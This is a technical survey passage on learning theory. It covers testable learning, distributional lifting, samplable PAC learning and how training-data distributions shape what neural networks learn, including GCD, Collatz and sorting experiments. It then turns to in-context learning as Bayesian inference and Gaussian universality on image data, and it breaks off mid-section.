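If F contains every function, this is the usual total variation distance, which makes testing for a Gaussian impossible. With a smaller F, the distance leaves out differences that no function in F can detect. If F has VC dimension d, about d/ε² examples are enough to tell whether P equals a given reference distribution or is further than ε from it. For halfspaces in 100 dimensions and ε = 0.05, that is about 40,000, up to a constant factor. Polynomially many examples are enough even if F contains all circuits up to some polynomial size, but finding the function that separates the distributions may take far too long.

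Bun and colleagues also give a bound that depends on the reference distribution through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in F can match coin-flip labels on a random sample. If this complexity is below about ε for samples of size m, roughly m examples suffice for the test. If it is well above ε at that size, the test needs at least on the order of √m examples.

Every testable learner for F yields a test of this kind. Bun and colleagues prove the converse for learners that can query labels at inputs of their choice. They also use such queries to obtain testable learners for halfspaces and decision trees. These learners always output a member of the class, which no earlier testable learner without queries could do.

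*Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to property testing. A property tester decides whether a target belongs to a class or is far from every function in it, ideally with much less data than learning would take. The paper's robust testers can also answer "Abstain", but must not do so if D is the assumed distribution. Any other answer must be correct with high probability under every D. The table counts examples and label queries together and treats ε as a constant.

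| Property | Assumed distribution, trusted | Robust tester | Every distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of some bits or their negations | Constant | Constant | About n^(1/3) |
| Halfspace, Gaussian inputs | Constant | At most about n^(2/3) | About n |
| Monotone function, uniform bits | About √n | Between about 2^(n^(1/4)) and 2^(√n) | 2^Ω(n) |

For monotone functions, even noticing that the inputs are unsuitable is very expensive.

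The halfspace result comes from a companion paper, *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026). Its tester estimates an input's distance from the supposed boundary in two ways. The first uses the average of f(x)x over Gaussian inputs, which is perpendicular to the boundary when f is a halfspace through the origin. The second uses the share of Gaussian inputs centred on x that have the same label as x. The two estimates agree if f is a halfspace. If f is far from every halfspace under D, they differ noticeably on average, provided that D puts few inputs where the second estimate is small. The tester can check this condition.

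Chen and colleagues also found that an existing result for Gaussian inputs depends unexpectedly heavily on the variance being the same in every direction. A tester that sees only random labelled examples needs about √n of them when the inputs are standard Gaussian in n dimensions. If the inputs are still Gaussian but their variance may differ between directions by even 1 per cent, every such tester needs on the order of n^(2/3) examples for a small enough ε. For a million dimensions, this raises the requirement from about 1,000 to about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

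All these methods assume that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed D, and none of them covers inputs that later follow a different distribution. They are also guaranteed to give an answer only when the data follow the assumed distribution. Photographs would fail the moment test at degree 2 because their pixels are correlated. A user could rescale the data to remove the correlations, but the higher moments would still have to match. A testable learner would protect the user from a false guarantee on such data, but it would probably not return a hypothesis.

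### Lifting a learner to more complicated inputs

Distributional lifting, which came up earlier for inputs that split into uniform pieces, extends a base learner to new distributions instead of rejecting them.

*Lifting uniform learners via distributional decomposition* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes the pieces with a decision tree. The tree reads up to d bits of the input, one after another, and all inputs that reach the same leaf are equally likely. The smallest possible d is the decision-tree complexity of D, which is 0 for the uniform distribution and at most n for any distribution.

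Their algorithm first reconstructs the tree. Let r(x) = 2^n D(x), so that r is 1 everywhere if D is uniform. The influence of bit i is the average absolute change in r(x) when x is a uniform input and a coin flip replaces its i-th bit. In the three-bit example with x₂ = x₁, r is 2 when the first two bits agree and 0 when they don't. The coin flip changes x₁ half the time, and r then changes by 2, so x₁ has influence 1. x₂ also has influence 1, and x₃ has influence 0. Splitting on x₁ lowers the total influence from 2 to 1, and then splitting on x₂ lowers it to 0. D is now uniform within each leaf, apart from two leaves that it never reaches.

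In general, the algorithm tries each of the O(d) most influential bits at every split and keeps the best tree. It then runs the uniform learner separately on the examples at each leaf. If that learner needs m examples, the procedure's running time and the number of examples it uses are both of order poly(n) · (dm/ε)^O(d).

The hard part is estimating influence. Random examples are enough if D is monotone, meaning that an input never becomes less likely when one of its bits changes from 0 to 1. For other distributions, the algorithm needs to choose values for some of the bits and get inputs from D that have those values. In a medical study, this would mean finding patients with any chosen combination of features, however rare.

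In 2025, Blanc and colleagues proved that random examples alone cannot do this first step. Distinguishing the uniform distribution from one that requires a tree of depth close to n takes on the order of 2^(n/2) examples. The hard case is again a D that is uniform over a random half of all strings. They therefore designed a lifter that never learns D:

1. For every choice of d bits and every setting of their values, it runs the base learner on the training examples that match, and stores the resulting hypothesis.
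2. It considers the trees of depth d, with the stored hypotheses at their leaves, and picks the one with the fewest mistakes on a separate set of labelled examples.

The correct tree is among the candidates, and its hypotheses are good because the inputs reaching each of its leaves are uniformly distributed. Most other trees give the base learner inputs for which it has no guarantee. That does no harm, since a tree with bad hypotheses does badly on the separate examples, and a wrong tree that does well is acceptable. There are about n^(2^d) trees, but for any given first split, the best tree has the best subtree on each side, so a recursive search finds the best tree overall in time n^O(d). With n = 100, step 1 runs the base learner about 1.3 million times for d = 3 and about 2 × 10¹⁶ times for d = 10. The number of examples needed grows more slowly, as 2^O(d) · poly(n).

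This lifter also tolerates noisy labels if the base learner does. The pieces can be non-uniform, since the lifter can start from any family of distributions that is closed under fixing some bits, such as independent bits with unequal biases.

The guarantee still depends on real inputs becoming simple once a few bits are known, and the procedure doesn't test this. But the separate labelled examples give a reliable estimate of the chosen hypothesis's error under any D, because the number of examples needed depends only on the number of trees. So if the labels are noiseless and D is too complicated, the user will see a high error rate instead of being falsely assured that the hypothesis is accurate.

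### Inputs that an efficient process can generate

Samplable PAC learning still requires one learner to work for many unknown distributions, but it excludes those that no efficient process could produce. The distribution D must be the output of a polynomial-size circuit that receives random bits. Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton introduced the model in 1993. One argument for it is that if sampling from D took too long, learning would be slow however fast the learner was. Another is that producing natural data presumably does not require solving intractable problems.

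*Samplability Makes Learning Easier* (Blanc et al., 2026) uses evasive sets to prove the separation mentioned earlier, between exponentially many examples in the standard model and polynomially many in this one. A set H of n-bit strings is evasive if no small circuit can generate inputs spread widely over H. Any circuit can store a few members of H and output those, so the definition excludes the k most likely members. H is (ε, k)-evasive for circuits of size s if every distribution that such a circuit generates gives the rest of H a probability below ε. A randomly chosen H has this property with k of order (s log s)/ε, because there are few small circuits compared with the number of possible sets.

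The class of all functions that are 0 outside H and arbitrary inside it has VC dimension equal to the size of H, so a learner that must succeed under every D needs exponentially many examples. If a circuit of size s generates the inputs, the learner can memorise the labels it sees and answer 0 for everything else. It then errs only on unseen members of H. About k/ε examples cover most of the probability of the k common members, and the other members hardly ever occur.

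With n = 100, s = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, this comes to about 50 million examples, ignoring constants. H can contain about 10²⁸ strings, and a distribution-free learner would need roughly that many examples.

This separation requires no unproved assumption, but most of the functions in the class are too complex for any small circuit to compute. Blanc and colleagues also prove a separation in running time for functions that small circuits can compute, but that result rests on two assumptions. The first, which is standard in cryptography, is that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. The second, which is new, is that some large evasive set has an efficient membership test. Proving the second would also prove that P ≠ NP, so a proof is unlikely soon. To support both assumptions, Blanc and colleagues note that the assumptions hold relative to a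 random oracle, meaning that they hold if every algorithm and circuit can consult the same completely random function.

The result concerns specially constructed classes, and many familiar hard cases remain hard. For example, anyone who knows the hidden direction in Tiegel's construction can generate its inputs efficiently, so restricting D to samplable distributions does not make noisy halfspaces easy to learn. The exact limit on circuit size also matters. For some classes, polynomially many examples suffice for circuits of size s, but exponentially many are needed for circuits larger by a factor of about n log s.

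Samplable learning assumes less about real data than any other approach here. It assumes only that some efficient process generated them. Blanc and colleagues describe this as a baseline that real distributions should meet rather than a description of them.

### Smoothed analysis

In smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the problem, and a small random perturbation then changes it. Spielman and Teng introduced the method in 2001 to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is fast in practice despite its exponential worst case. In learning theory, the perturbation may apply once to the input distribution D or separately to each input. Examples of the first kind are the result of Kalai, Samorodnitsky and Teng on DNF formulas with slightly perturbed biases, and the random mean shifts that help gradient descent.

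Noise on each input can supply the property that the perceptron and the moment test both needed. Suppose D is arbitrary and every coordinate of each input has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to it. Along any direction, the density of the noisy inputs is at most 1/(σ√(2π)). With σ = 0.1, any slab of width 0.01 therefore has a probability of at most 4 per cent, whatever D is, so an adversary who chooses D cannot concentrate the noisy inputs near the boundary.

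The argument assumes that the noise exists, has roughly this form and does not depend on the target. Measurements of length or brightness may meet these conditions, but a yes-or-no answer on a form does not. The labels are correct if the target assigns them after the noise is added. If it assigns them before, the noise moves some inputs across the boundary, and the learner gets wrong labels where inputs are hardest to classify. Some classes remain hard to learn even with smoothing, as the earlier hardness result for two-layer networks with noisy weights and inputs shows.

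## Training data as a design choice and as a source of prior knowledge

A theorem's assumption of uniform inputs describes data that come from somewhere else, but people who generate their own training examples choose the input distribution. A programmer who wants a network to learn arithmetic can produce any number of problems with correct answers, and has to decide how often each kind appears. Drawing every number with equal probability is also a choice, even if it looks neutral, and several experiments show how much the choice matters.

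### Greatest common divisors

In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers up to a million. Each network reads the digits of both numbers and writes the digits of the answer. Charton measured each network's accuracy on uniformly drawn pairs and counted how many of the GCDs from 1 to 100 it could predict correctly.

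With uniform training pairs in base 10, the best network was right on 84.7 per cent of uniform test pairs, but it could produce only 13 of the 100 GCDs. All 13 are products of a power of 2 and a power of 5, and divisibility by these can be checked from a number's last digits. When the GCD was not one of the 13, the network output the largest of them that divides both numbers, so it gave 5 when the GCD was 15 and 1 when it was 7. The accuracy was still high because small GCDs are common. Two random numbers have GCD k with probability 6/(π²k²), which is 61 per cent for k = 1.

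Charton then drew the training numbers log-uniformly, which makes one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones. Among 300 million pairs drawn this way, about 33 million consist of two numbers below 100, compared with about three under uniform sampling. Although the test pairs were still drawn uniformly, accuracy on them rose to 97.6 per cent, and the number of correct GCDs rose to 48. Charton suggests that the network memorises easy cases, as children memorise multiplication tables, and that this helps it learn the hard ones, but the experiment is weaker evidence for this explanation than for the gain itself.

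| Training numbers | GCDs in the training set | Correct GCDs up to 100 | Accuracy on uniform pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | As they fall, 1/k² | 13 | 84.7% |
| Log-uniform | As they fall, 1/k² | 48 | 97.6% |
| Log-uniform | Log-uniform, 1/k | 65 | 94.3% |
| Uniform | Uniform from 1 to 100 | 10, rising to 17 | Erratic, from 81% to 4% within three epochs |

In the last row, every GCD from 1 to 100 is equally common in training, and the network's answers become unstable. When the network can test only for factors of 2 and 5, it cannot distinguish between GCDs divisible by neither, such as 1, 3, 7 and 9. Under the natural distribution, 84 per cent of the pairs in this group have GCD 1, so 1 is the best guess. With balanced GCDs, the group's 40 members are equally common, so no guess is better than another. In three successive epochs (rounds of 300,000 training examples), the network's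 most common answer for the whole group was 1, then 19, then 73. The frequency of each answer in the training set had acted as a prior over answers, and balancing the data removed it.

### Rebalancing the Collatz problem

Rebalancing did not help on a harder arithmetic task. In a Collatz sequence, an odd number n becomes (3n + 1)/2 and an even number becomes n/2. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, had networks predict directly the number reached from an odd start after a run of k upward steps and the k′ halvings that follow. From 7 the sequence goes 11, 17, 26, 13, so k = 3, k′ = 1 and the answer is 13.

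If n is a uniformly drawn odd number, a given pair (k, k′) has probability 2^−(k+k′). Networks learned the pairs roughly in order of frequency. They got a quarter of the inputs right once they had learned k = k′ = 1, and more with each new pair. The rarity of long runs therefore seemed to be the obstacle to learning, as the rarity of small numbers had been for GCDs.

Charton and Narayanan tested this by drawing k uniformly or log-uniformly from 1 to 16, leaving the distribution of k′ and the test set unchanged. Networks given numbers in odd bases then learned almost nothing. In base 9, accuracy fell from 82.8 per cent to 0.1 per cent with uniform k and 0.3 per cent with log-uniform k. Accuracy also fell in 22 of the 28 even bases with uniform k. With log-uniform k, it fell in 16 of them and rose slightly in the other 12.

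Charton and Narayanan infer that odd-base networks may need the natural distribution to start learning. Uniform sampling reduces the share of the easiest pair, k = k′ = 1, from 25 per cent to about 3 per cent, so the network has fewer easy examples to start from. But log-uniform sampling leaves that share near 15 per cent and odd-base networks still fail, so the pair's scarcity doesn't obviously explain the failure.

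### Perfect accuracy and missing skills

A network can reach perfect accuracy on uniformly drawn data without learning the whole task. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to sort four numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 9,999. The networks soon reached perfect accuracy on these lists. But when the lists contained four-digit numbers that differed only in the last digit, the networks got the order of those digits right about 70 per cent of the time. On lists in which every number had a different length, such as 15, 4, 5303, 920, accuracy stayed below 10 per cent.

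Uniform sampling rarely produces either kind of list. Nine out of ten numbers below 10,000 have four digits, so the four numbers in a list all have different lengths only about once in 57,000 lists. Two numbers differ only in their last digit in about 0.6 per cent of lists. A network that guesses on all these lists can still have an error rate well below 1 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced uniform sampling with a "doubly balanced" scheme. Each number is equally likely to have three or four digits, and lists whose numbers share zero, one or two leading digits are equally common, apart from chance matches. Designing this scheme requires knowing in advance which skills sorting involves. The final test error was 1.7 per cent, but some errors were still more common on particular lists. Networks sometimes swapped digits between two numbers, producing numbers that were not in the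 input. This happened in 6.6 per cent of lists when the second and fourth digits of the two middle numbers implied opposite orders, and in 3.6 per cent when they implied the same order.

The same paper shows that uniform sampling can hide a signal, much as a parity of several uniform bits is uncorrelated with any single bit. When four uniform numbers from 0 to 999 are added, the units digit of the total is independent of the units digit of any one of them, because the other three shift it by a uniformly random amount. The same is true of the tens and hundreds digits. Only the thousands digit of the total correlates with single input digits. The other output digits become correlated with the input digits in their column once the carry out of that column is known, because without a carry the output digit is at least as large as each digit in the column.

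In most of the versions Zhao and colleagues tried, the networks learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last, the reverse of how people add. In one test, they wrote the answers units first and left the thousands digit out of the training loss. The error on the other three digits stayed near 90 per cent, the same as guessing.

### Skewed difficulty and learning curves

In text, a few words and patterns are very common and most are rare. A language model's error falls roughly as a power of the amount of training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, used an artificial task to test whether these uneven frequencies help explain how the error falls. The inputs were arithmetic expressions modulo 23, with lengths from 1 to 10. In one training set, all lengths were equally common. In the other, length L had a weight proportional to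 1/L², so about 65 per cent of the examples had length 1 and about 0.6 per cent had length 10.

With uniform lengths, the loss fell almost in a straight line, without the power law typical of text. Under both distributions, the networks learned short expressions before long ones, and the overall loss fell fastest when they were learning many examples at once. Wang and colleagues tested the second network on data with the same skewed lengths, so its results don't show which sampling gives the better model. They also measured when a model learns each word or word fragment in real text, then gave more weight to passages whose parts are learned in a chosen stage of training. The loss fell 11 per cent faster.

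Skewed data do not always determine the shape of the learning curve. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, generate inputs with a hierarchy of rules. A label expands into a pair of hidden symbols, each of these into another pair, and so on down to the visible symbols. Each symbol has m possible expansions. At one level, usually the lowest, the k-th most common expansion has probability proportional to 1/k^(1+a). At the other levels, all expansions are equally likely.

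When the network has to recover the label, the skew matters a great deal. Take 25 symbols at each level, 25 expansions per symbol, two levels and a = 1. If all expansions are equally likely, the network learns them together at about 15,600 examples, and the error drops sharply. With the skew, it needs about 1,000 examples for the most common expansions and about 630,000 for the rarest, and the error eventually falls only as one over the square root of the number of examples. (These figures come from a scaling formula that leaves out constant factors.)

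When the network instead has to predict the last visible symbol from the others, the power law still holds after the distribution changes. For 32 symbols and 8 expansions per symbol, learning one more level of the hierarchy takes about 64 times as many examples and divides the remaining avoidable loss by about 4. The avoidable loss therefore falls as the number of examples to the power −1/3. (The paper prints the general exponent with the wrong sign.) Skewing the lowest-level rules changes the final loss and the details of the curve, but not either ratio. In experiments, transformers followed the same power law with uniform rules, with skewed rules, and even with a single rule per symbol.

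### When the test distribution is the wrong one to train on

PAC learning draws training and test examples from the same D, which makes it natural to think that D is also the best distribution to train on. The GCD networks are a counterexample, and a much simpler one needs no network. Suppose that there are only two inputs, A and B, with unrelated labels, and that the learner memorises what it sees. At test time, A appears 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent. After ten training examples from the same distribution, the learner meets an input it has never seen with probability

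0.9 × 0.1¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ = 3.5 per cent,

almost all of which comes from B. If the training examples are split evenly, the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1 per cent. The best split is 56 to 44, which gives 0.05 per cent. The test distribution spends nine examples out of ten on A, although one is enough.

The mismatch in that case reduces the number of examples needed. A mismatch can also reduce computation, though proving this requires a cryptographic assumption. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom functions, which are families of functions, each selected by a secret key, whose values no efficient algorithm can tell from coin flips without the key. Take such a family on 100-bit inputs with 100-bit keys, and change each function at 100 special inputs so that its value at the i-th special input is the i-th bit of the key. Suppose test inputs are uniform.

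A learner trained on a billion uniformly random inputs has about a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of seeing a special one. Without special inputs, the labels look random, and no efficient learner can predict new ones noticeably better than guessing. If only the training distribution changes, so that half of the inputs are special, the learner has every bit of the key after about 1,040 examples on average and can then compute the function on all inputs without error.

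The assumption is necessary because the uniform examples contain enough information for learning. A learner with unlimited time could try all 2¹⁰⁰ keys, and about 1,450 uniform examples would be enough for 5 per cent error with 95 per cent confidence. If one-way functions did not exist, a faster search might be possible.

The construction is artificial, but training on biased bits makes parities easier to learn for a similar reason. In both cases the designer has to know which inputs are informative for the task, and the choice of examples passes that knowledge to the learner.

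### Acquiring a bias from many tasks

A designer can go further and choose the distribution of whole tasks. Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) describes a learner that gets its bias from other tasks instead of a programmer. Each task is a joint distribution over inputs and labels, and an "environment" Q is a distribution over tasks. The learner draws several tasks from Q and some examples from each. It then picks the hypothesis class, from a given family, whose best members fit these tasks well on average, and uses that class for the next task.

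Suppose that inputs are 1,000 uniform bits and every task depends on the same unknown bit, which the label copies in some tasks and reverses in others. A learner with five examples of one task cannot tell which bit matters, since about 62 of the other 999 match or reverse all five labels by chance. With five examples from each of four tasks, a given wrong bit is consistent with all the labels with probability 1 in 65,536, so the right bit is the only consistent one about 98.5 per cent of the time. The learner then needs only one example of a new task to tell whether the label copies or reverses that bit. Without the earlier tasks, it would need 17 examples of the new task to be equally sure of the whole rule.

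Baxter's bounds have the same form. Each task needs on the order of a + b/n examples, where n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples needed to learn a task once the right class is known, and b, which is split across the tasks, is the number needed to find that class. These guarantees hold for any environment Q, just as PAC guarantees hold for any D, but they require the next task to come from the same Q. If the next label depends on a different bit, the acquired class contains no good rule for it.

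Training on more tasks does not protect the learner from duplicated bits. If bit 7 always equals the relevant bit in the earlier tasks, the learner may rely on bit 7 and fail on a new task whose inputs include cases where the two bits differ.

### Training a network to use a chosen prior

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, build a prior into a network by generating its training data. Their prior-data fitted networks train on synthetic datasets. For each dataset, they draw a new target function from a prior P, draw inputs, label them with the function, and hide one label. The network receives the remaining labelled examples, S, and the input x whose label is hidden, and outputs a probability for each possible label. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, and it predicts missing labels in a real dataset from the labelled examples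 in the same way.

The training loss is −log q(y | x, S), where q is the probability that the network gave to the hidden label y. Averaged over the synthetic datasets, it equals

E[KL(p(· | x, S) ‖ q(· | x, S))] + a constant,

where p is the exact Bayesian prediction under the prior P. The divergence is zero only when q equals p, so reducing the loss moves the network towards Bayesian prediction, although nobody has programmed it to apply Bayes' rule.

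For example, suppose 90 per cent of the training sequences come from a fair coin and 10 per cent from a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time. Out of a million sequences, about 28,125 from the fair coin and 32,768 from the biased one begin with five heads. The sixth flip is heads in half of the first group and four-fifths of the second, which makes 40,277 of the 60,893 sequences. A network that minimises the loss must therefore predict heads with probability 0.66 after five heads. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because five heads raise the probability of the biased coin from 0.10 to 0.54, and 0.46 × 0.5 + 0.54 × 0.8 = 0.66.

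| Share of sequences from the biased coin | Predicted chance of heads before any flips | After five heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The five flips are the same in every row. The frequencies in the generated data have become the prior weights of the trained network.

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) apply the method to spreadsheets in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. They train a neural network on millions of artificial tables, generated from random networks of causes and effects, and then use it on real tables with up to 10,000 rows. They report that it predicts better on such tables than earlier methods. The prior has to give enough weight to the kinds of relationships found in real tables, but the artificial tables need not look exactly like any real one.

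### In-context learning and the limits of the Bayesian reading

Language models do something similar when a prompt contains a few worked examples and the model continues the pattern with no change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. One explanation treats it as Bayesian inference, with the mixture of tasks in the training text as the prior.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models update their predictions about coin flips according to Bayes' rule. Before seeing any flips, the models often favoured one side, even when the prompt described the coin's bias. As the prompt showed more flips, their predictions changed broadly as the rule requires. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors rather than faulty updating.

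Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied a stricter test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Suppose a predictor gives heads a probability of 0.66 after five heads, then samples the sixth flip from its own prediction. If it is exactly Bayesian and treats the order of the flips as irrelevant, its average probability of heads on the seventh flip must still be 0.66. Several language models violated this condition. The two results are compatible, since a model can update roughly correctly and still fail an exact test.

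Networks trained on artificial tasks can depart from their training prior in a more useful way. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression problems whose coefficients came from a fixed pool. With a small pool, the networks behaved like a Bayesian learner that considers only the coefficients in the pool. With a large enough pool, they behaved as if any coefficients were possible. They then did slightly worse than the exact Bayesian learner on the training tasks, but much better on new tasks, which a prior restricted to the pool rules out.

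The variety of training tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) drew the coefficients from a limited range of directions. Networks trained on a narrow range worked only within it, but those trained on a wide enough range also worked for directions that never occurred in training.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to restore the Bayesian account. It treats the network as combining two strategies, one that memorises the training tasks and one that generalises, with more weight on a strategy the simpler it is and the lower its loss. This closely predicts the networks' behaviour. But the bias towards simplicity comes from the network and its training procedure, so the distribution of training tasks supplies only part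 of the prior.

The two-coin example shows why training data doesn't fully determine a network's predictions. Suppose the trained network is given flips of a coin that lands heads 95 per cent of the time. The exact Bayesian prediction approaches 0.8 and stays there, because the prior contains no other biased coin. Yet only about two in a million training sequences would have 95 or more heads in the first 100 flips, so the training loss hardly constrains what the network predicts after such a run. It might predict 0.8 or 0.95, depending on its inductive bias.

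### The next task still has an input distribution

When pretraining turns a distribution over tasks into a prior, the inputs of the next task still have a distribution of their own. If the inputs are drawn independently of the target, the posterior weight of a function f after m examples is proportional to

P(f) × D(x₁) × … × D(x_m)

if f fits all the labels, and zero otherwise. The factors D(x₁) to D(x_m) are the same for every f, so they cancel when the weights are scaled to add up to 1. Knowing D would not change the exact Bayesian prediction.

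Suppose the prior makes every threshold θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the largest negative example so far is 0.3 and the smallest positive one is 0.9. The threshold is then equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, so an input at 0.6 is positive with probability 1/2, whatever the input distribution D is. If most inputs fall in this range, the learner will make many mistakes at first but will soon narrow it. If few inputs fall there, the learner will make few mistakes and learn little more about θ.

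A trained network only approximates this calculation, and D affects the approximation. If no synthetic dataset contained an input between 0.4 and 0.8, training did not force the network to output 1/2 at 0.6. Even if its prior over thresholds is exactly right for the next task, its predictions could be wrong because the input distribution has changed.

The factors also fail to cancel if the generator links inputs to targets. For example, if a designer places thresholds only where inputs are sparse, the trained network would treat a gap in the unlabelled inputs as evidence about θ. This builds the cluster assumption into the network, which may then make errors on tasks where the labels are unrelated to the gaps.

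## How well Gaussian theory predicts learning on real data

Some formulas derived for Gaussian inputs closely predict how well a learner will do on photographs, provided that the Gaussian has the photographs' mean and covariance. This holds even though photographs look nothing like draws from a standard Gaussian and would immediately fail a moment test. A formula's accuracy depends on the target and the learner as well as on the input distribution D.

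### Gaussian universality

We can replace the inputs of a learning problem with draws from the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance as D, while keeping the learner, the number of examples n and the rule that labels the inputs. Gaussian universality holds for the training error or the test error if this replacement doesn't change that error in the limit as n and the number of dimensions d grow in a fixed ratio. It can hold for only one of the two errors.

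A Gaussian theory describes images of 28 by 28 pixels only by their mean and covariance, which come to about 308,500 numbers. A sample from a Gaussian with the covariance of photographs looks like smooth clouds, without edges or objects.

Images sampled from a Gaussian have no natural labels, because they don't show recognizable objects such as cats. Many experiments therefore keep the real images but replace their labels with an invented target, such as a random linear function of the input, which can be computed for Gaussian samples too. These experiments test whether real images behave like Gaussian inputs, but not whether the theory works for the labels that people care about.

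Dandi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models*, replace the data with a Gaussian mixture instead of a single Gaussian, so the replacement can keep the real labels. Each class has its own Gaussian, with that class's mean and covariance, and a draw from the "trousers" Gaussian has the label "trousers".

### Why many weak features look Gaussian

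A linear model depends on an input x only through a weighted sum θ·x, and a sum of many small, nearly independent terms is close to Gaussian whatever distribution each term has. Suppose the inputs are 100 independent, uniform bits with values ±1, and every weight is 1/10. The sum has mean 0 and variance 1, and its fourth power averages 2.98, compared with 3 for a standard Gaussian. If one bit has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, the fourth power averages 1. If the weights are all 1/10 but the bits are copies of one another, the sum is always +10 or −10, so it is far from Gaussian even though the weight is spread evenly.

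Dandi and colleagues make this an assumption, which they call the crucial one in their theorems. Within each class, θ·x must have nearly the same distribution as it would with the matching Gaussian, for every weight vector θ that the learner may use. This resembles the fooling distance of Bun and colleagues, since the two distributions may differ in any way that cannot be detected from a single weighted sum. Under this assumption and some technical ones, the training error is universal, and under further conditions so is the test error.

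How well Gaussian theory predicts learning also depends on the target. Uniform ±1 bits and standard Gaussian inputs have the same mean and covariance, but f(x) = x₁² is constant on the bits, so there is nothing to learn. On the Gaussian inputs, it has variance 2. If the target is instead the square of an evenly weighted sum of 100 bits, scaled so that the sum has variance 1, the target's variance is 1.98, close to the Gaussian value.

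Random features can produce the averaging artificially. The learner receives many numbers of the form σ(w·x) in place of the pixels x, where each w is a random vector and σ is a fixed curve such as tanh. Every feature mixes all the pixels, so no feature matters much by itself. Training the vectors w can undo this. *Are Gaussian data all you need?* (Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Ba and colleagues that universality still holds after a few training steps on these vectors but fails after many.

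### Clusters, and targets that align with them

Images of digits form clusters, one or more for each digit, so a single Gaussian seems a poor description of them. Suppose the inputs form two equally common clusters, each with variance 1 in every direction, centred at +3 and −3 along one direction. The whole dataset then has variance 10 along that direction.

The clusters are irrelevant if the label is the sign of a coordinate perpendicular to that line, because the inputs are standard Gaussian along that coordinate. But if the label is the sign of the coordinate along the line, a learner that puts the boundary at 0.5 instead of 0 makes mistakes much less often on the clustered inputs than on Gaussian ones. It misclassifies 0.3 per cent of the clustered inputs, because few of them lie near the boundary, and 6.3 per cent of inputs from a Gaussian with variance 10.

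Pesce and colleagues derive the general version for linear models, using a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. If the target's direction is uncorrelated with the cluster centres, and the loss and labels are symmetric, the positions of the centres affect neither error in the limit. If the clusters also have the same covariance, a single Gaussian gives both errors correctly.

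Clusters of different widths can break universality even when the target does not depend on them. Suppose half of the inputs have variance 0.01 in every direction and the other half have variance 1.99. The overall variance is 1, but the fourth moment along any direction is 5.94 instead of the Gaussian value of 3. Summing many coordinates does not remove the difference, because all the coordinates of an input are large or small together.

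For ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, Pesce and colleagues give an exact formula for the effect of alignment. In one case, the formula gives a test error 67 per cent lower for the two clusters above than for a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. This case has 1.2 examples per dimension, a penalty of 0.7 and a noiseless linear target of unit size that points along the line between the centres.

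They count this as a failure of universality, but their comparison omits the variance added by the distance between the clusters. The standard formula for ridge regression on a single Gaussian with variance 10 along the line gives the same 67 per cent reduction, and the two formulas agree for any degree of alignment. One Gaussian is therefore enough here if it has the covariance of the whole mixture. Matching the covariance doesn't fix the example with the misplaced boundary, because the covariances there already match.

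### What the experiments with random targets show

Pesce and colleagues tested their predictions on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small greyscale photographs (CIFAR-10). They passed the images through random features, drew a random linear target, added noise, and fitted ridge and logistic regression. Training and test errors closely matched the Gaussian predictions, including the peak in test error when the number of examples equals the number of features.

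The random target makes this a favourable case for Gaussian theory, because a random direction in 784 dimensions typically has a correlation of only 0.036 with any given cluster centre. Real labels, such as whether a digit is odd or even, usually follow the clusters.

Without random features, the results were mixed. On raw CIFAR-10 images, the training error of least squares still matched the theory, but the test error clearly deviated from it. The match is weaker evidence than it looks. When the labels are a linear function plus noise of variance Δ, and n exceeds d, least squares absorbs a fraction d/n of the noise. Its average training error is therefore

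Δ(1 − d/n)

for any inputs that span all d directions, Gaussian or not. The test error has no such identity. For Gaussian inputs it approaches Δ/(1 − d/n), so with n = 2d and Δ = 0.3 the training error is 0.15 and the test error 0.6. Only the test error depends on the input distribution here, and it is the one that failed to match.

Dandi and colleagues tested labels that follow the clusters. They trained a generative network to produce Fashion-MNIST images of a requested class, computed 1,176 random features of each generated image, and trained classifiers to distinguish odd-numbered classes from even-numbered ones. The errors agreed with those on a mixture of ten Gaussians. Describing the mixture takes about 6.9 million numbers, far more than a single Gaussian takes.

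### Learning curves for kernel regression on images

*Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) goes further, because its learner, kernel regression, can fit curved functions and some of its targets come from real labels. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input from the labels of similar training inputs, using a fixed function K(x, x′), called the kernel, to measure similarity. This is equivalent to fitting a linear model to a long list of fixed features of the input. Theorists study kernel regression partly because very wide neural networks can behave like it.

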